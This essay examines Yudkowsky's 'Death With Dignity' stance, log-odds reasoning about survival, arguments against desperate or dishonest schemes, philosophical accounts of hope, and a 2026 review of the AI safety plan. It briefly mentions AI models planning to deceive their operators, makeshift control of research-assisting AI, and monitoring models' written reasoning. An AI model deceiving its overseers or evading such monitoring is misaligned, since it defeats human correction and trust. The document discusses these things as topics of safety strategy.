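Yudkowsky came up with the concept of a pivotal act and is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, but for years he has argued against desperate schemes. He thinks people should admit how bad the odds are, keep doing work that improves them a little, and stay honest. His fullest statement of this view is a post of 1 April 2022 titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy".

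### The post of April 2022

Yudkowsky began by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. MIRI had not solved it, and he thought Christiano's research plans were too complicated to work in time. He had a little more respect for Chris Olah's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but thought that at best it might let someone at an AI company warn that a model could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the company would carry on because its rivals were close behind.

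People who believe humanity has almost no chance of surviving AI will find it hard to keep working, since even doubling that chance would leave it at about 0%. Yudkowsky suggested that they change their goal, at least emotionally, to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view, humanity would have very little dignity if it died without noticing the danger. It would have more if somebody warned the company building the AI first, or even tried and failed to find evidence for a warning. By this standard, Olah's work is worthwhile even if it comes too late. So is MIRI's failed attempt to solve the alignment problem, because otherwise nobody would have known whether the problem was easy.

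Actions that would make humanity's end more dignified, such as honest warnings and serious research, would also make survival more likely, even though the slogan sounds like advice on losing gracefully and many readers found it demotivating. The same actions would leave people better placed to use the kind of miracle Yudkowsky had described in 2021. He told readers not to count on one, because misunderstanding a hard problem usually leads to bad surprises. A rocket whose engineers misunderstand it usually explodes early, and it hardly ever turns out to need half the fuel they planned for.

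The date of the post caused some confusion. In its last few lines an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky says that of course it is, then hints that it isn't. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Soares that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was meant to be funny partly because believing that the odds are poor isn't a strategy. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, but MIRI had not given up and did not expect its staff to share his outlook. In a survey Bensinger ran a year earlier, two of the five MIRI researchers who responded put the risk from AI above 95%, and the other three put it at 70% or a little less. Even so, Speyer quotes the post at length in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a solstice gathering, and admits to not knowing how seriously to take it.

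### Log odds

Yudkowsky also measured dignity in bits, using humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit to the log odds, so a project that doubles humanity's odds of survival adds one bit of dignity.

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:999 to 1:499. Raising it from 50% to 67% also roughly doubles them, from 1:1 to 2:1, so each is a gain of about one bit. But with eight billion people alive, the first improvement saves 8 million lives on average and the second about 1.3 billion.

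It may seem perverse to treat these as equal. The reason for doing so is that several small improvements can build on one another:

| Doublings of the odds | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 51% |

The first four doublings hardly change the chance of survival, but without them the other six would only raise it to 6%. People who contribute early will see almost no result from their work, but they can see that they have made progress if they count in bits.

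A graph of the chance of survival against log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Yudkowsky had already used this curve in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), but to argue for giving up. In this fictional dialogue, an investor asks a security expert to help a drone company whose boss doesn't take security seriously. The expert guesses that good advice might improve the odds from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against. That is a gain of more than two bits in log odds, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%, and she says that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. Unlike the investor, who can put her money into another company, people trying to prevent extinction have only one world to save, although they can still choose between projects.

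Log odds work badly as a final goal. One reader of the 2022 post imagined a gamble that leaves the chance of survival at either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The average is 0.55%, so the gamble is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But someone who maximises average log odds would turn it down, because by that measure it is only as good as a guaranteed 0.32%. They might even avoid learning how bad things are, since finding out could lower the average log odds.

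Yudkowsky replied that in the long run "you play for absolute probabilities". He said bits are a guide for the short run, when the chance of survival is very low and people expect more opportunities to improve it. He compared this to a gambler who can stake everything he has on a 51% chance of doubling it. Each bet gains him 2% on average, but if he takes ten in a row, he has only a 0.12% chance of avoiding ruin.

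### Two projects

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. The first would double the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% in the world she thinks she lives in. The second would do nothing in that world but would add ten percentage points if alignment turned out to be much easier than she believes, which she gives a 1% chance. Each project adds about 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, or eight million lives on average. But if she counts bits only on the mainline, the first project earns one bit and the second earns none.

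The mistake is to consider only the mainline. Suppose that in the easier world, humanity would have a 30% chance without her. Her overall estimate of survival is then about 0.4%, and either project raises it to about 0.5%, a gain of roughly a third of a bit. Speyer similarly points out that a person's best model of the future may be much darker than their overall estimate, which should allow for the model being wrong. Yudkowsky defined dignity by humanity's odds of survival, which ought to cover both worlds, but most of his advice is about working on the mainline.

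The easier world matters even for a project that helps in both worlds. Suppose the chance of survival in the easier world is 50%, and a project adds one bit in either world. The project raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points in the likely world and 16.7 in the easier one. Weighted by each world's probability, the easier one supplies more than 60% of the benefit. So even a deeply pessimistic researcher should ask whether her work would be useful if she is wrong.

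### Assuming that a favourite plan will work

Yudkowsky's main worry about acting as if an unlikely world were real is that people who do it rarely stop at one assumption. For example, someone with a clever scheme may reason that everyone will die anyway if the objections to it are correct, so he might as well assume they are wrong.

For example, a researcher has a method for testing whether AI models are honest. It needs five more years of work, so she assumes that AI progress will slow down. It also requires access to AI companies' best models, so she assumes that they will grant it. Then a colleague shows that the method fails on models much smarter than people, and she assumes that somebody will fix this. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three hold. Even if her method would then add 50 percentage points to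 humanity's chance of survival, it adds only 0.4 points on average. A dull project that adds half a point without relying on any of these assumptions would be better.

Convenient assumptions are often related, which raises the chance that they all hold. A government that forced companies to slow down might also force them to admit outside researchers. If the second and third assumptions each had a 50% chance once the first was true, all three would hold 5% of the time and her method would be worth 2.5 points. Yudkowsky complains that people who think this way don't keep count of their assumptions at all. In the 2017 dialogue, the investor wants to assume that the expert is wrong, because winning looks unlikely otherwise. The expert replies that a person might do this once in a lifetime, and that doing it more often is "sheer madness".

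This is a good argument against forgetting how unlikely one's assumptions are, but a much less convincing one against openly making an unlikely bet. The researcher with two projects can choose the one that depends on alignment being easy, as long as she remembers that it probably isn't. She goes wrong if she starts to believe that alignment is easy and, for example, opposes a law to slow down AI because she thinks it is unnecessary.

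Yudkowsky also thinks plans in a new and dangerous field are much less likely to work than they seem. If a plan seems to have a 40% chance of working, he puts the real chance at 0%, and he would give perhaps 50% to a plan that seemed certain to work even to him. He bases this on experience with rockets and computer security and offers no data. If people took the rule literally, they would have to reject nearly every plan, including the modest ones he likes.

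The rule makes more sense for plans whose supporters answer every criticism by saying we are doomed otherwise. Yudkowsky expects these plans to do harm, because people who dismiss objections tend to design plans badly and take money and staff from better projects. One reader gave the example of starting a third world war for a supposed 2% chance of aligning AI afterwards. Even in the threshold model, a bold plan loses its advantage if it is bad enough on average, and Yudkowsky seems to think most desperate plans are that bad.

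### Being ready for good news

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he thinks people in the worlds where humanity survives faced the facts and kept improving their poor chances until something unexpectedly went well. By then, they had the resources and the clear heads to use it. People who have staked everything on one scheme are prepared only for the particular surprise it depends on.

Suppose ten surprises could save the world, each has a 1% chance of happening, and at most one of them will happen. A group that bets everything on one of them adds at most one percentage point to the chance of survival. A group with skilled staff, spare money and the trust of officials might have a 20% chance of making use of whichever one occurs, which adds two points. If this general preparation gave the group only a 5% chance, it would add half a point, and the single bet could be better.

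Bensinger suggested, for example, that people could prepare by building teams that are very good at running machine learning experiments, or by recruiting physicists who might have fresh ideas about alignment. They could also think about which surprises are plausible and what the first signs of each would be. Another commenter suggested electing a president who understands the problem. This would make the government more likely to act on a warning from scientists, as Roosevelt did on Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb, though it wouldn't solve the problem.

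Yudkowsky's description of the worlds where humanity survives is a guess, because nobody can inspect them. The hockey example gives some reason to doubt it. Many of the teams that equalise in the last minutes have removed their goalkeeper, and some of the surviving worlds may likewise have taken a wild risk that paid off. He is right only if wild risks almost never pay off in this field. But unlike most desperate schemes, skilled teams and honest advisers would also be valuable if the odds were much better than he thinks.

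### Lying and other violations

The imaginary reader in the 2022 post next asks whether people should lie about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and raise more money. Yudkowsky says no, because if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate with others or among themselves.

Researchers might discover a way to make AI safe that works only if three companies and two governments adopt it within a month. Those companies and governments would have to believe the researchers almost immediately, and they won't if the researchers have misled them for years. Similarly, a scientist who exaggerates her results to legislators may win a vote this year and find that nobody listens when she has something more important to tell them.

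Yudkowsky won't stay quiet about the danger just to avoid causing panic, because he tried that for years and didn't think it had helped. But he doesn't think honesty requires people to run through the streets shouting about doom. That would make everyone who accepts the danger look foolish, so he tells people to have their breakdowns in private or with a trusted friend.

His other argument is that desperate violations won't save the world, so a decent person who committed them would give up her principles for nothing. Perhaps she would give them up if that really saved the world, but, as he wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure".

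The commenter who would break ethical rules for a one in 100,000 chance of success could reply that such a chance would save 80,000 lives on average. But a lie told for that chance might also have a one in 50,000 chance of wrecking an effort that would otherwise have worked, which would lose 160,000 lives on average. Nobody can estimate such tiny chances well enough to say which is larger, and a person who already wants to lie is a poor judge of both.

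Yudkowsky thinks some people are especially bad at noticing downsides like these. If someone suggests robbing a bank to help the poor, a good consequentialist, who believes the right action is the one with the best consequences, immediately thinks of the chance of getting caught and of what happens to a society where people do this. Others see only the money reaching the poor, and Yudkowsky tells them to stop calculating and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong. This is sensible advice, but the people who most need it are unlikely to realise it applies to them.

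In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) applies the argument to violence. If the head of an AI company had a change of heart and tried to shut it down, the owners would find a replacement. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would delay extinction slightly and save nobody. He compares a desperate attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A movement that turns to violence also loses the sympathy of the public and of politicians.

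He does want states to use force if necessary. He proposes an international treaty to supervise the specialised chips used for large AI systems. Member states would destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. The difference, he argues, is that everyone would know the rules in advance and could avoid the force by obeying them.

### If a violation would work

These arguments mostly assume that violating one's standards wouldn't work. Yudkowsky was open about this in 2022, when he called himself only a "relatively safe" person to be around, because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world. If an adviser thinks that humanity has a 40% chance of surviving and that one well-placed lie would raise it to 60%, an argument that assumes the lie would fail gives her no reason to be honest.

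In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries often sincerely believe that they are seizing power for everyone's benefit, then use it to benefit themselves. He suspects that evolution favoured this pattern. If so, the feeling that breaking a rule would serve the greater good is weak evidence that it would.

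Suppose a man faces 1,000 temptations to break an ethical rule, and breaking it would be right in ten of them. He recognises nine of these, but his bias also leads him to approve of breaking the rule in 10% of the other 990 cases, or 99. When he feels sure that he should break the rule, he is therefore right only one time in 12. If desperation raised that 10% to 30%, he would be right only one time in 34.

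He might try to correct for his bias and redo the calculation. In *Ethical Injunctions*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky objects that the same biased mind would make the correction. He has noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules. Rules also protect people from dangers they haven't thought of. For example, a liar has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it, and a single failure can wipe out everything gained so far.

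Yudkowsky supports such rules because he thinks they have good consequences, so he finds it hard to make them absolute. Philosophers ask whether it is right to kill one innocent person if doing so is certain to save five. He first replies that no human could be that certain, then admits that this avoids the question.

His real-life example is the sinking of the Hydro, a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic research during the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three companions slipped aboard to sabotage it. When a watchman found them, they told him they were hiding from the Gestapo, and he let them stay. They decided not to warn him because a warning might endanger the mission. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he still can't condemn what they did.

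Yudkowsky came closest to an unconditional rule when he wrote about promises. *Prices or Bindings?*, from October 2008, is about whether a person should keep her word even when breaking it would save the world. In one of his cases, a man tells a confessor who has promised secrecy that he plans to wipe out humanity the next day. Yudkowsky didn't find it obvious, as most people would, that the confessor should tell someone. His reason was that the man spoke only because he expected her to keep the secret. If everyone knew that confessors talk when the stakes are high enough, people with such plans would never confess them. This may be a good reason to be the kind of person who keeps promises, but it's hard to accept that the confessor should stay silent once the man has told her.

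The 2008 essays therefore give the adviser a strong reason to distrust her estimate that a lie would raise the odds from 40% to 60%, even though they don't prove that lying is always wrong. It would help if people with nothing to gain from her plan agreed with it. But she can't ask many people about a lie without giving it away, so lies are unusually hard to check.

### Working less and staying sane

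Yudkowsky doesn't think accepting poor odds means working as hard as possible until the end. He worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance was around 50%, and partly burned himself out doing it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and being kinder to himself.

A bit is worth the same at any odds, so counting in bits gives no reason to slow down as the odds get worse. His reason for slowing down makes sense only in terms of absolute probability. Doubling the odds of survival adds 16.7 percentage points when the chance is 50%, but only 0.1 points when it is 0.1%. A person who thinks her work multiplies the odds in this way has good reason to take more evenings off as they get worse, but a person whose work lowers the risk by a fixed amount does not.

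Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He gave a fuller answer than usual in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published in December 2025. As a fiction writer, he considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and he doesn't want to act it out. He also tries not to make the catastrophe about himself. When Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman how guilty he felt about the atomic bomb, Truman was furious, and Yudkowsky sympathises with Truman.

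The last method is to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky compares this to a trick he sometimes uses to get out of bed, in which he pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and then lets his body do it. He insists that the picture is a plan and that he isn't tricking himself into a false belief. He thinks people often behave badly under stress partly because they expect to, so he refuses to picture himself falling apart when bad news comes.

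He calls sanity "a skill issue", meaning that people can hope to get better at it, but adds that someone with a chemical problem in the brain may need medication. He doubts that his own methods will work for many others. Raymond Arnold, who had requested the essay, replied that similar advice had helped him become less melodramatic about AI risk, which is encouraging but is only one person's experience.

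A commenter objected that people also need to know what to do. Someone who has always hoped to leave a mark on the world may have no idea how to respond sanely to its end. One reply offered a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly", which people could replace as soon as they thought of something better. Staying still would be an improvement for a researcher whose work is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it. Another commenter worried that Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists was a mistake, since some of those who ask how he copes may be frightened and ready to listen.

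## The case for keeping hope while the odds are poor

Many people who agree with Yudkowsky that the odds are terrible dislike his talk of dying with dignity. They think most people work better when trying to win, and that a person can try to win without expecting to.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, made this case in April 2022 in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He assumed for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to raise its log odds of survival. He objected only to the attitude of "dying with dignity". When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, and he didn't find that inspiring.

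His alternative came from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix about the card game Magic: The Gathering. Players who are far behind often try to limit the damage, which usually just means losing more slowly. Rose said they should instead identify their "outs", the unlikely draws that could still let them win, and plan for one of those.

Suppose a player's opponent has 8 life points left, and her own deck has 30 cards, two of which are spells that deal 5 damage. If she defends this turn, drawing one spell won't be enough to win, and she will lose a few turns later. If she attacks, her opponent drops to 5 points, but she leaves herself open and will lose next turn unless she draws one of them. She should attack, because that gives her a 1 in 15 chance of winning and defending gives her none.

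Ladish thought his strategy was "identical" to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. He warned people against staking everything on one clever scheme. He expected them to spend most of their time looking for things that could improve the odds, such as new research ideas, exceptionally talented people or policies that would allow more time, but he wanted them to do it with hope. He had stopped matching his own mood to the odds, and thinking about a glorious future helped him get up each morning.

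The card game fits this strategy less well than Ladish suggests. The player in the example gives up her defence for the sake of one card, while Yudkowsky wants people to be ready for whichever surprise comes. Ladish's suggestions, such as finding talented people, are also general preparation. He is therefore right that he and Yudkowsky mostly agree about what to do, but a reader who remembers only the slogan might behave more like the card player.

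Ladish's main evidence that Yudkowsky's attitude does harm was a conversation with a leading alignment researcher, who told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their own motivation. Ladish concluded that the problem was real but didn't know how big it was. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, but much less confident that his own slogan would be better for people in general.

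### Different attitudes for different people

An anonymous reader called AI_WAIFU objected more fiercely in *That's great and all, but with all due respect*, a comment under Yudkowsky's post that dismisses the slogan with an obscenity and calls it "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU said they would work much harder for a "catgirl volcano lair", a joking name for a wonderful future, than for dignity. They also didn't want to look back, if humanity survived, on having made dignity their goal. They ended by resolving to think carefully, make a plan, play some stirring music and get to work.

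Another reader, Vaniver, replied with a story about a man who devotes his life to building a time machine because it would be so valuable. He grows more pessimistic but feels the stakes are too high to give up. His plans are crazy because they all have to assume that time travel is possible. If he aimed lower, he might invent a flying car. The story is a good warning about determined people, but AI_WAIFU was disagreeing with Yudkowsky about attitude, and a determined person can still choose her projects soberly.

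Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, loved both the post and the comment. He thought the two attitudes suit different people, but that those who follow AI_WAIFU may lose sight of reality and those who follow Yudkowsky may lose motivation. He recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works.

Bensinger's advice is sensible, but it can be hard to tell which attitude works. A researcher will soon notice if a new attitude gives her more energy, but may take years to notice that it has made her judgement worse. The advice also doesn't settle which attitude a writer with thousands of readers should recommend.

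Some people may need both attitudes at different times. One commenter on Ladish's post went through something like mourning in 2017 and thought it had been important, but didn't want to feel that way during ordinary tasks. Another preferred Yudkowsky's attitude because they thought people who face the likelihood of death early will be calmer later. If survival depends on a stroke of luck shortly before someone builds AGI, it would be bad for the people in charge to panic for the first time then.

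### When nobody knows the outs

Several commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the main weakness of the comparison with Magic was that a player knows which cards are in her deck, while people working on AI risk may mistake something for an out or ruin outs they never noticed. For example, a campaigner who thinks a total ban on AI is the only hope might publicly humiliate researchers at an AI company, one of whom would otherwise have warned the government in time.

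Sometimes the best hope is that things aren't as bad as they look. One commenter pointed out that a player in that position should usually just play well, because if things are better than they look, a desperate move would waste that good luck.

Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, but said this was just as much of a problem for people trying to add dignity. He knew of none himself, but was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would come up with one. This is a reasonable answer, but it drops most of the card player's method, which starts from a list of outs. One commenter concluded that if the advice is really to learn more about the state of the game, people should drop the slogan.

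Another commenter defended "dignity" as the better guide for people who don't know their outs. Even when two plans both seem to leave humanity with a 0% chance, a person can often tell which is saner and more serious. The commenter compared this to tidying code when you don't know where the bugs are.

The commenter also objected that the slogan doesn't work for large groups. He or she imagined 100 people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, and expected them to get in one another's way. One might try to stop all AI development while another helps the most careful company to get ahead. Ladish's reply didn't address this directly. He thought that too few people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones.

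The commenter who had stressed unknown outs added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. The commenter expected Ladish's post to help most readers but worried that "it doesn't take many" of the others to outweigh the good. If the post led 1,000 readers to do better work, and each lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. One reader whose desperate scheme raised the risk by 0.2 points would outweigh that benefit twice over.

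Ladish accepted the worry but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. Incompetence also makes some plans more harmful. A clumsy campaign to frighten the public, for example, could discredit everyone who warns about AI.

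The comparison with card games also leaves out the harm an action can do. In Magic, any win is better than any loss, so a player should take her best chance of winning, however small it is. One commenter noted that a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. Someone following "play to your outs" would take the action in both cases, provided it was the best chance available. Ladish had written that the slogan does not justify carrying out bad plans, and he was frustrated that people expected more caveats. He complained that nobody who writes about standing up to bullies should have to add that murdering them is wrong.

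### Hope and good gambles

Philosophers have long argued about whether it makes sense to hope for something very unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most modern discussions start by defining hope as wanting something and believing that it is possible but not certain. By this definition, nearly everyone who works on AI risk has hope, including Yudkowsky. But many philosophers think the definition is incomplete, because two people can want the same thing equally and give it the same odds, yet one hopes while the other despairs.

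Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, adds that a person who hopes spends time picturing what it would be like to get what she wants. This is pleasant in itself and gives her a rest from her troubles. It also keeps her attention on the goal and often leads her to think of new ways to reach it. Ladish's experience with the glorious future is similar. Critics of Bovens point out, however, that people in despair can also picture what they want.

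Bovens also thinks hope helps people accept good gambles. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take 100 of them. Each bet gains him $50 on average, and over 100 bets he has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. Bovens thinks people turn down single bets like this because they fixate on the possible loss, and that hope draws their attention back to the possible gain.

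A researcher might need the same help. If she tries five independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, she has a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, but she may never start if she looks at each project alone and sees a 90% chance of failure. This reasoning applies only to losses she can recover from. It doesn't support a plan that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. Bovens thinks people also need fear to keep them out of bad gambles.

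He also warns that hope makes wishful thinking harder to resist, just as peanuts are harder to resist when they are within reach. One reason is that hope does improve some people's chances, since someone who hopes to jump across a creek may jump better. People then feel that hope must help in general, even though it does nothing for the weather at Sunday's picnic. Hope may help an AI researcher finish a difficult proof, but it can't make alignment itself easier.

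### Acting as if success were likely

Pettit (2004) goes further than Bovens and argues in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* that hopeful people deliberately act on an assumption they may not believe. He introduces the idea with advice for people renovating their homes. If a builder quotes $100,000, they should plan as if the work will cost $110,000. Even if they believe the quote, acting on the higher figure protects them against an overrun and means they don't have to change their plans every time the price of timber moves.

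Pettit sees hope as the same thing in reverse. A person acts as if the result she wants will happen, or has a good chance of happening, so that she doesn't lose heart. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they stop trying hard, which makes the chance even smaller. If they act with hope, they can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". He adds that hope keeps a person steady when the evidence changes from day to day, which would be useful in a field with alarming news every week.

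The argument is even stronger for groups. Each volunteer in a campaign for an AI treaty may doubt that the others will do their share, and if they all act on that doubt, the campaign collapses. Pettit thinks groups hold together because their members openly agree to act as if everyone will contribute and the effort will work. In a group, acting on that assumption helps make it true. Critch made much the same point in his warning about self-fulfilling pessimism, which Yudkowsky passed on in 2021.

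But Pettit's advice looks much like what Yudkowsky warns against, which is acting on convenient assumptions because the truth is discouraging. Pettit even allows a hopeful person to ask others not to go through the evidence with her, since her hope might not survive it. By his account, the researcher might reasonably have asked her colleague not to tell her that her honesty test fails on models much smarter than people.

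Pettit argues that the hopeful person is not deceiving herself, because she knows the real odds and will admit them if asked. This partly answers Yudkowsky, who worries that people lose track of how unlikely their assumptions are. But a plan that depends on a false assumption will fail whether or not the person who made it knew the real odds.

The comparison with the builder also leaves out how much harm a mistake can do. A family that plans for $110,000 and pays $100,000 has $10,000 to spare. A researcher who acts as if her method will work may see no need for a backup, or for a law that slows AI down, and if she is wrong, other people could suffer as well.

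A small calculation shows what each of them gets right. Suppose her method has a 10% chance of working. A colleague's test would reveal half of the cases in which it would fail, early enough for her to switch to another project with an 8% chance of working. Losing heart would halve her chance of success on either project.

| | Keeps heart | Loses heart |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the result of the test | 13.6% | 6.8% |
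| Refuses to hear it | 10% | 5% |

If going through the evidence would make her lose heart whatever the result, Pettit is right that she does better to avoid it, because her chance of success is then 10% rather than 6.8%. If only a bad result would discourage her, she should hear it, because she would lose heart only when her method was bound to fail anyway. Her overall chance would then be 11.8%. She does best if she can hear any result and keep working with energy. Refusing to listen is a fallback for people who lose heart as soon as anyone discusses the odds, and it becomes less attractive if their mistakes can hurt others.

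A researcher may be able to hear bad news without losing heart if she uses different attitudes for different purposes. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by a parent who thinks the world is doomed, treats what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel as four separate questions. A researcher could choose her project using her honest estimate of the odds, stop thinking about the odds while she works, and review the evidence every few months. Pettit compares hope to making a plan, which people normally stick to until they learn something new.

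Someone who works on AI risk may not need to pretend that she will succeed. The philosopher Catherine Rioux argues that a person can seriously decide to pursue a difficult goal without believing she will achieve it, and that hope can motivate her instead.

### Treating a small chance as reason enough

In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin gives an account of hope that largely avoids this conflict. On her account, to hope for something is to treat certain feelings, plans and imaginings about it as justified. Against Pettit, she argues that hopeful people accept the odds and think them good enough to try, and that they don't usually describe themselves as acting as if the odds were better.

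Her main example is two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess, who have joined a trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. Both know the odds and badly want to be cured. Alan says he joined mainly to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance. Fredericks (2016), reviewing the book in *How We Hope*, sums up the difference between two such people by saying that one calls a cure unlikely but possible, while the other calls it possible but unlikely.

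In Martin's view, Bess does two things that the simple definition leaves out. She decides that a 1% chance is enough to permit her to act on her wish for a cure, and she then treats that wish as a reason to make plans, daydream or feel optimistic. Another review, Stonestreet's *How We Hope*, explains that the evidence alone should determine the probability. How Bess responds to it is a practical question that depends on her other goals. The same 1% might justify one person in planning for the future and another only in daydreaming about it.

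So a person can have Martin's kind of hope without making convenient assumptions. Bess can join the trial and still write a will. A researcher who gives her method a 1% chance can decide that this justifies two years of work, while also supporting a law to slow AI down in case the method fails. This is very close to openly making an unlikely bet, which Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out.

Stonestreet asks about people who can't help hoping. Alan might find himself making plans for next year while thinking that he shouldn't, and it is unclear how Martin could explain this if hope depends on what a person thinks is justified. The same could easily happen to an AI researcher who knows her method has failed but keeps planning around it. She is making a mistake by Martin's account, but the account may not help her stop.

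Martin also doubts that hope has any special power to motivate people. In *Hopes and Dreams* (2010), she argues that hope basically motivates people the way any desire they endorse does, although some ways of expressing it, such as daydreaming, can add a different kind of influence. If she is right, a gloomy researcher who wants humanity to survive and fully approves of acting on that wish already has most of what Ladish recommends, and might work just as hard even while disliking the word "hope".

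### How small a chance is enough

Most philosophers set no minimum probability for hope, but some think that reasonable hope needs one. Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons to. A single cut-off would be hard to defend, because what a person can reasonably do about a 1% chance depends on what is at stake and what they would have to give up to try. Many people who wouldn't cancel a picnic over a 1% chance of rain would join Bess's trial.

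A person who thinks that nothing she does will change the outcome can still hope that humanity survives, as long as she thinks there is some chance it will. This hope doesn't give her a reason to work on AI risk, but Pettit thinks it can keep her from collapsing and neglecting the things she can affect, such as her friendships or her children's schooling.

Blöser and Stahl argue in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* (2017) that a person can have good reason to keep a hope even if it isn't useful, because it is part of who she is. This may be the best way to understand AI_WAIFU's refusal to become someone whose goal was a dignified death. Identity is a good reason to keep hoping, but it isn't evidence that any particular plan will work.

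## The case for doubting that the outcome is settled

Some people respond to hopelessness by asking whether it is justified. The April 2026 series *Have we already lost?* is the most thorough attempt, and it checked which parts of the plan that many people in AI safety were following in mid-2024 had survived.

### The plan of 2024

The first step was to gain time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise to stop if tests showed their models had become too dangerous. The second was to build AI that could help with research but was still weak enough to control. The control methods could be makeshift, as long as they worked on models that doubled or tripled researchers' productivity. The third was to use this help to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The writer thinks this last step got the least attention, and that many people hoped to improvise.

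The plan's supporters assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, and that researchers couldn't solve alignment in time without help from AI. They therefore invested heavily in Anthropic, which they expected to do safety research, set an example with its promises and give them some influence. They also worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on safety methods for existing models.

One reader objected that this was the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had worked to keep different plans viable. If so, this plan's failure would be weaker evidence that everyone has lost.

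### What went wrong

The writer, who helped draft the original proposal for company promises, now doubts that voluntary promises will hold. Most other companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, and many of these never mention withdrawing a model. Elon Musk's xAI may already have broken its policy, and *Have we already lost?* adds that Anthropic has weakened its own.

AI also improved so quickly that the writer could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which leaves less time for every step. The most ambitious research, including work on interpretability, had not produced a major success.

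The writer's fourth worry is that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If the company is wrong about an important question, or if profit distorts its judgement, few people outside it could correct the mistake. Several readers thought this exaggerated. One called it false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. Another said outsiders struggle with technical work because small models don't show most of the worrying behaviour, and because a company may already have made the same discovery without publishing it.

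Finally, the US administration openly opposes "AI safety", has revoked earlier measures and has antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. The writer also called the administration stupid and corrupt. One reader replied that nobody can win national agreement on AI if half the voters feel hated, though another pointed out that the post hadn't insulted voters.

Each of these setbacks damages one part of the plan, so the writer can treat them as reasons to change the plan. For example, the plan always included a less popular way to buy time: a careful company would get many months ahead of its rivals and use the lead to work on safety. In 2024 few people thought Anthropic could do this. By April 2026 its best models were about as good as OpenAI's, although it had less computing power. The concentration of talent that worries the writer therefore also makes this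 fallback more plausible. But the fallback works only if the company knows how to use its lead, and Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

### The hopeful signs

The writer gives several reasons for still doubting that the outcome is settled. Hardly anyone who builds or regulates AI wants to die, so most of them would oppose a launch they knew would be disastrous. The American public distrusts AI. Government safety institutes and company safety teams have mostly survived. Makeshift alignment methods have kept working on more capable models than some people expected, and models' written reasoning still reflects how they reach their answers accurately enough to be useful for monitoring them.

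Some of the bad news also has a good side. Fast progress has made the danger easier to see. For example, Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. American hostility has also made European governments more willing to act on their own. *Have we already lost?* gives the example of European troops deployed to Greenland, though one reader answered that there were only about 200 of them, without heavy equipment. Another reader couldn't see how a European leader would slow Anthropic down, but noted that the Netherlands makes equipment used to produce advanced chips and could refuse to supply it.

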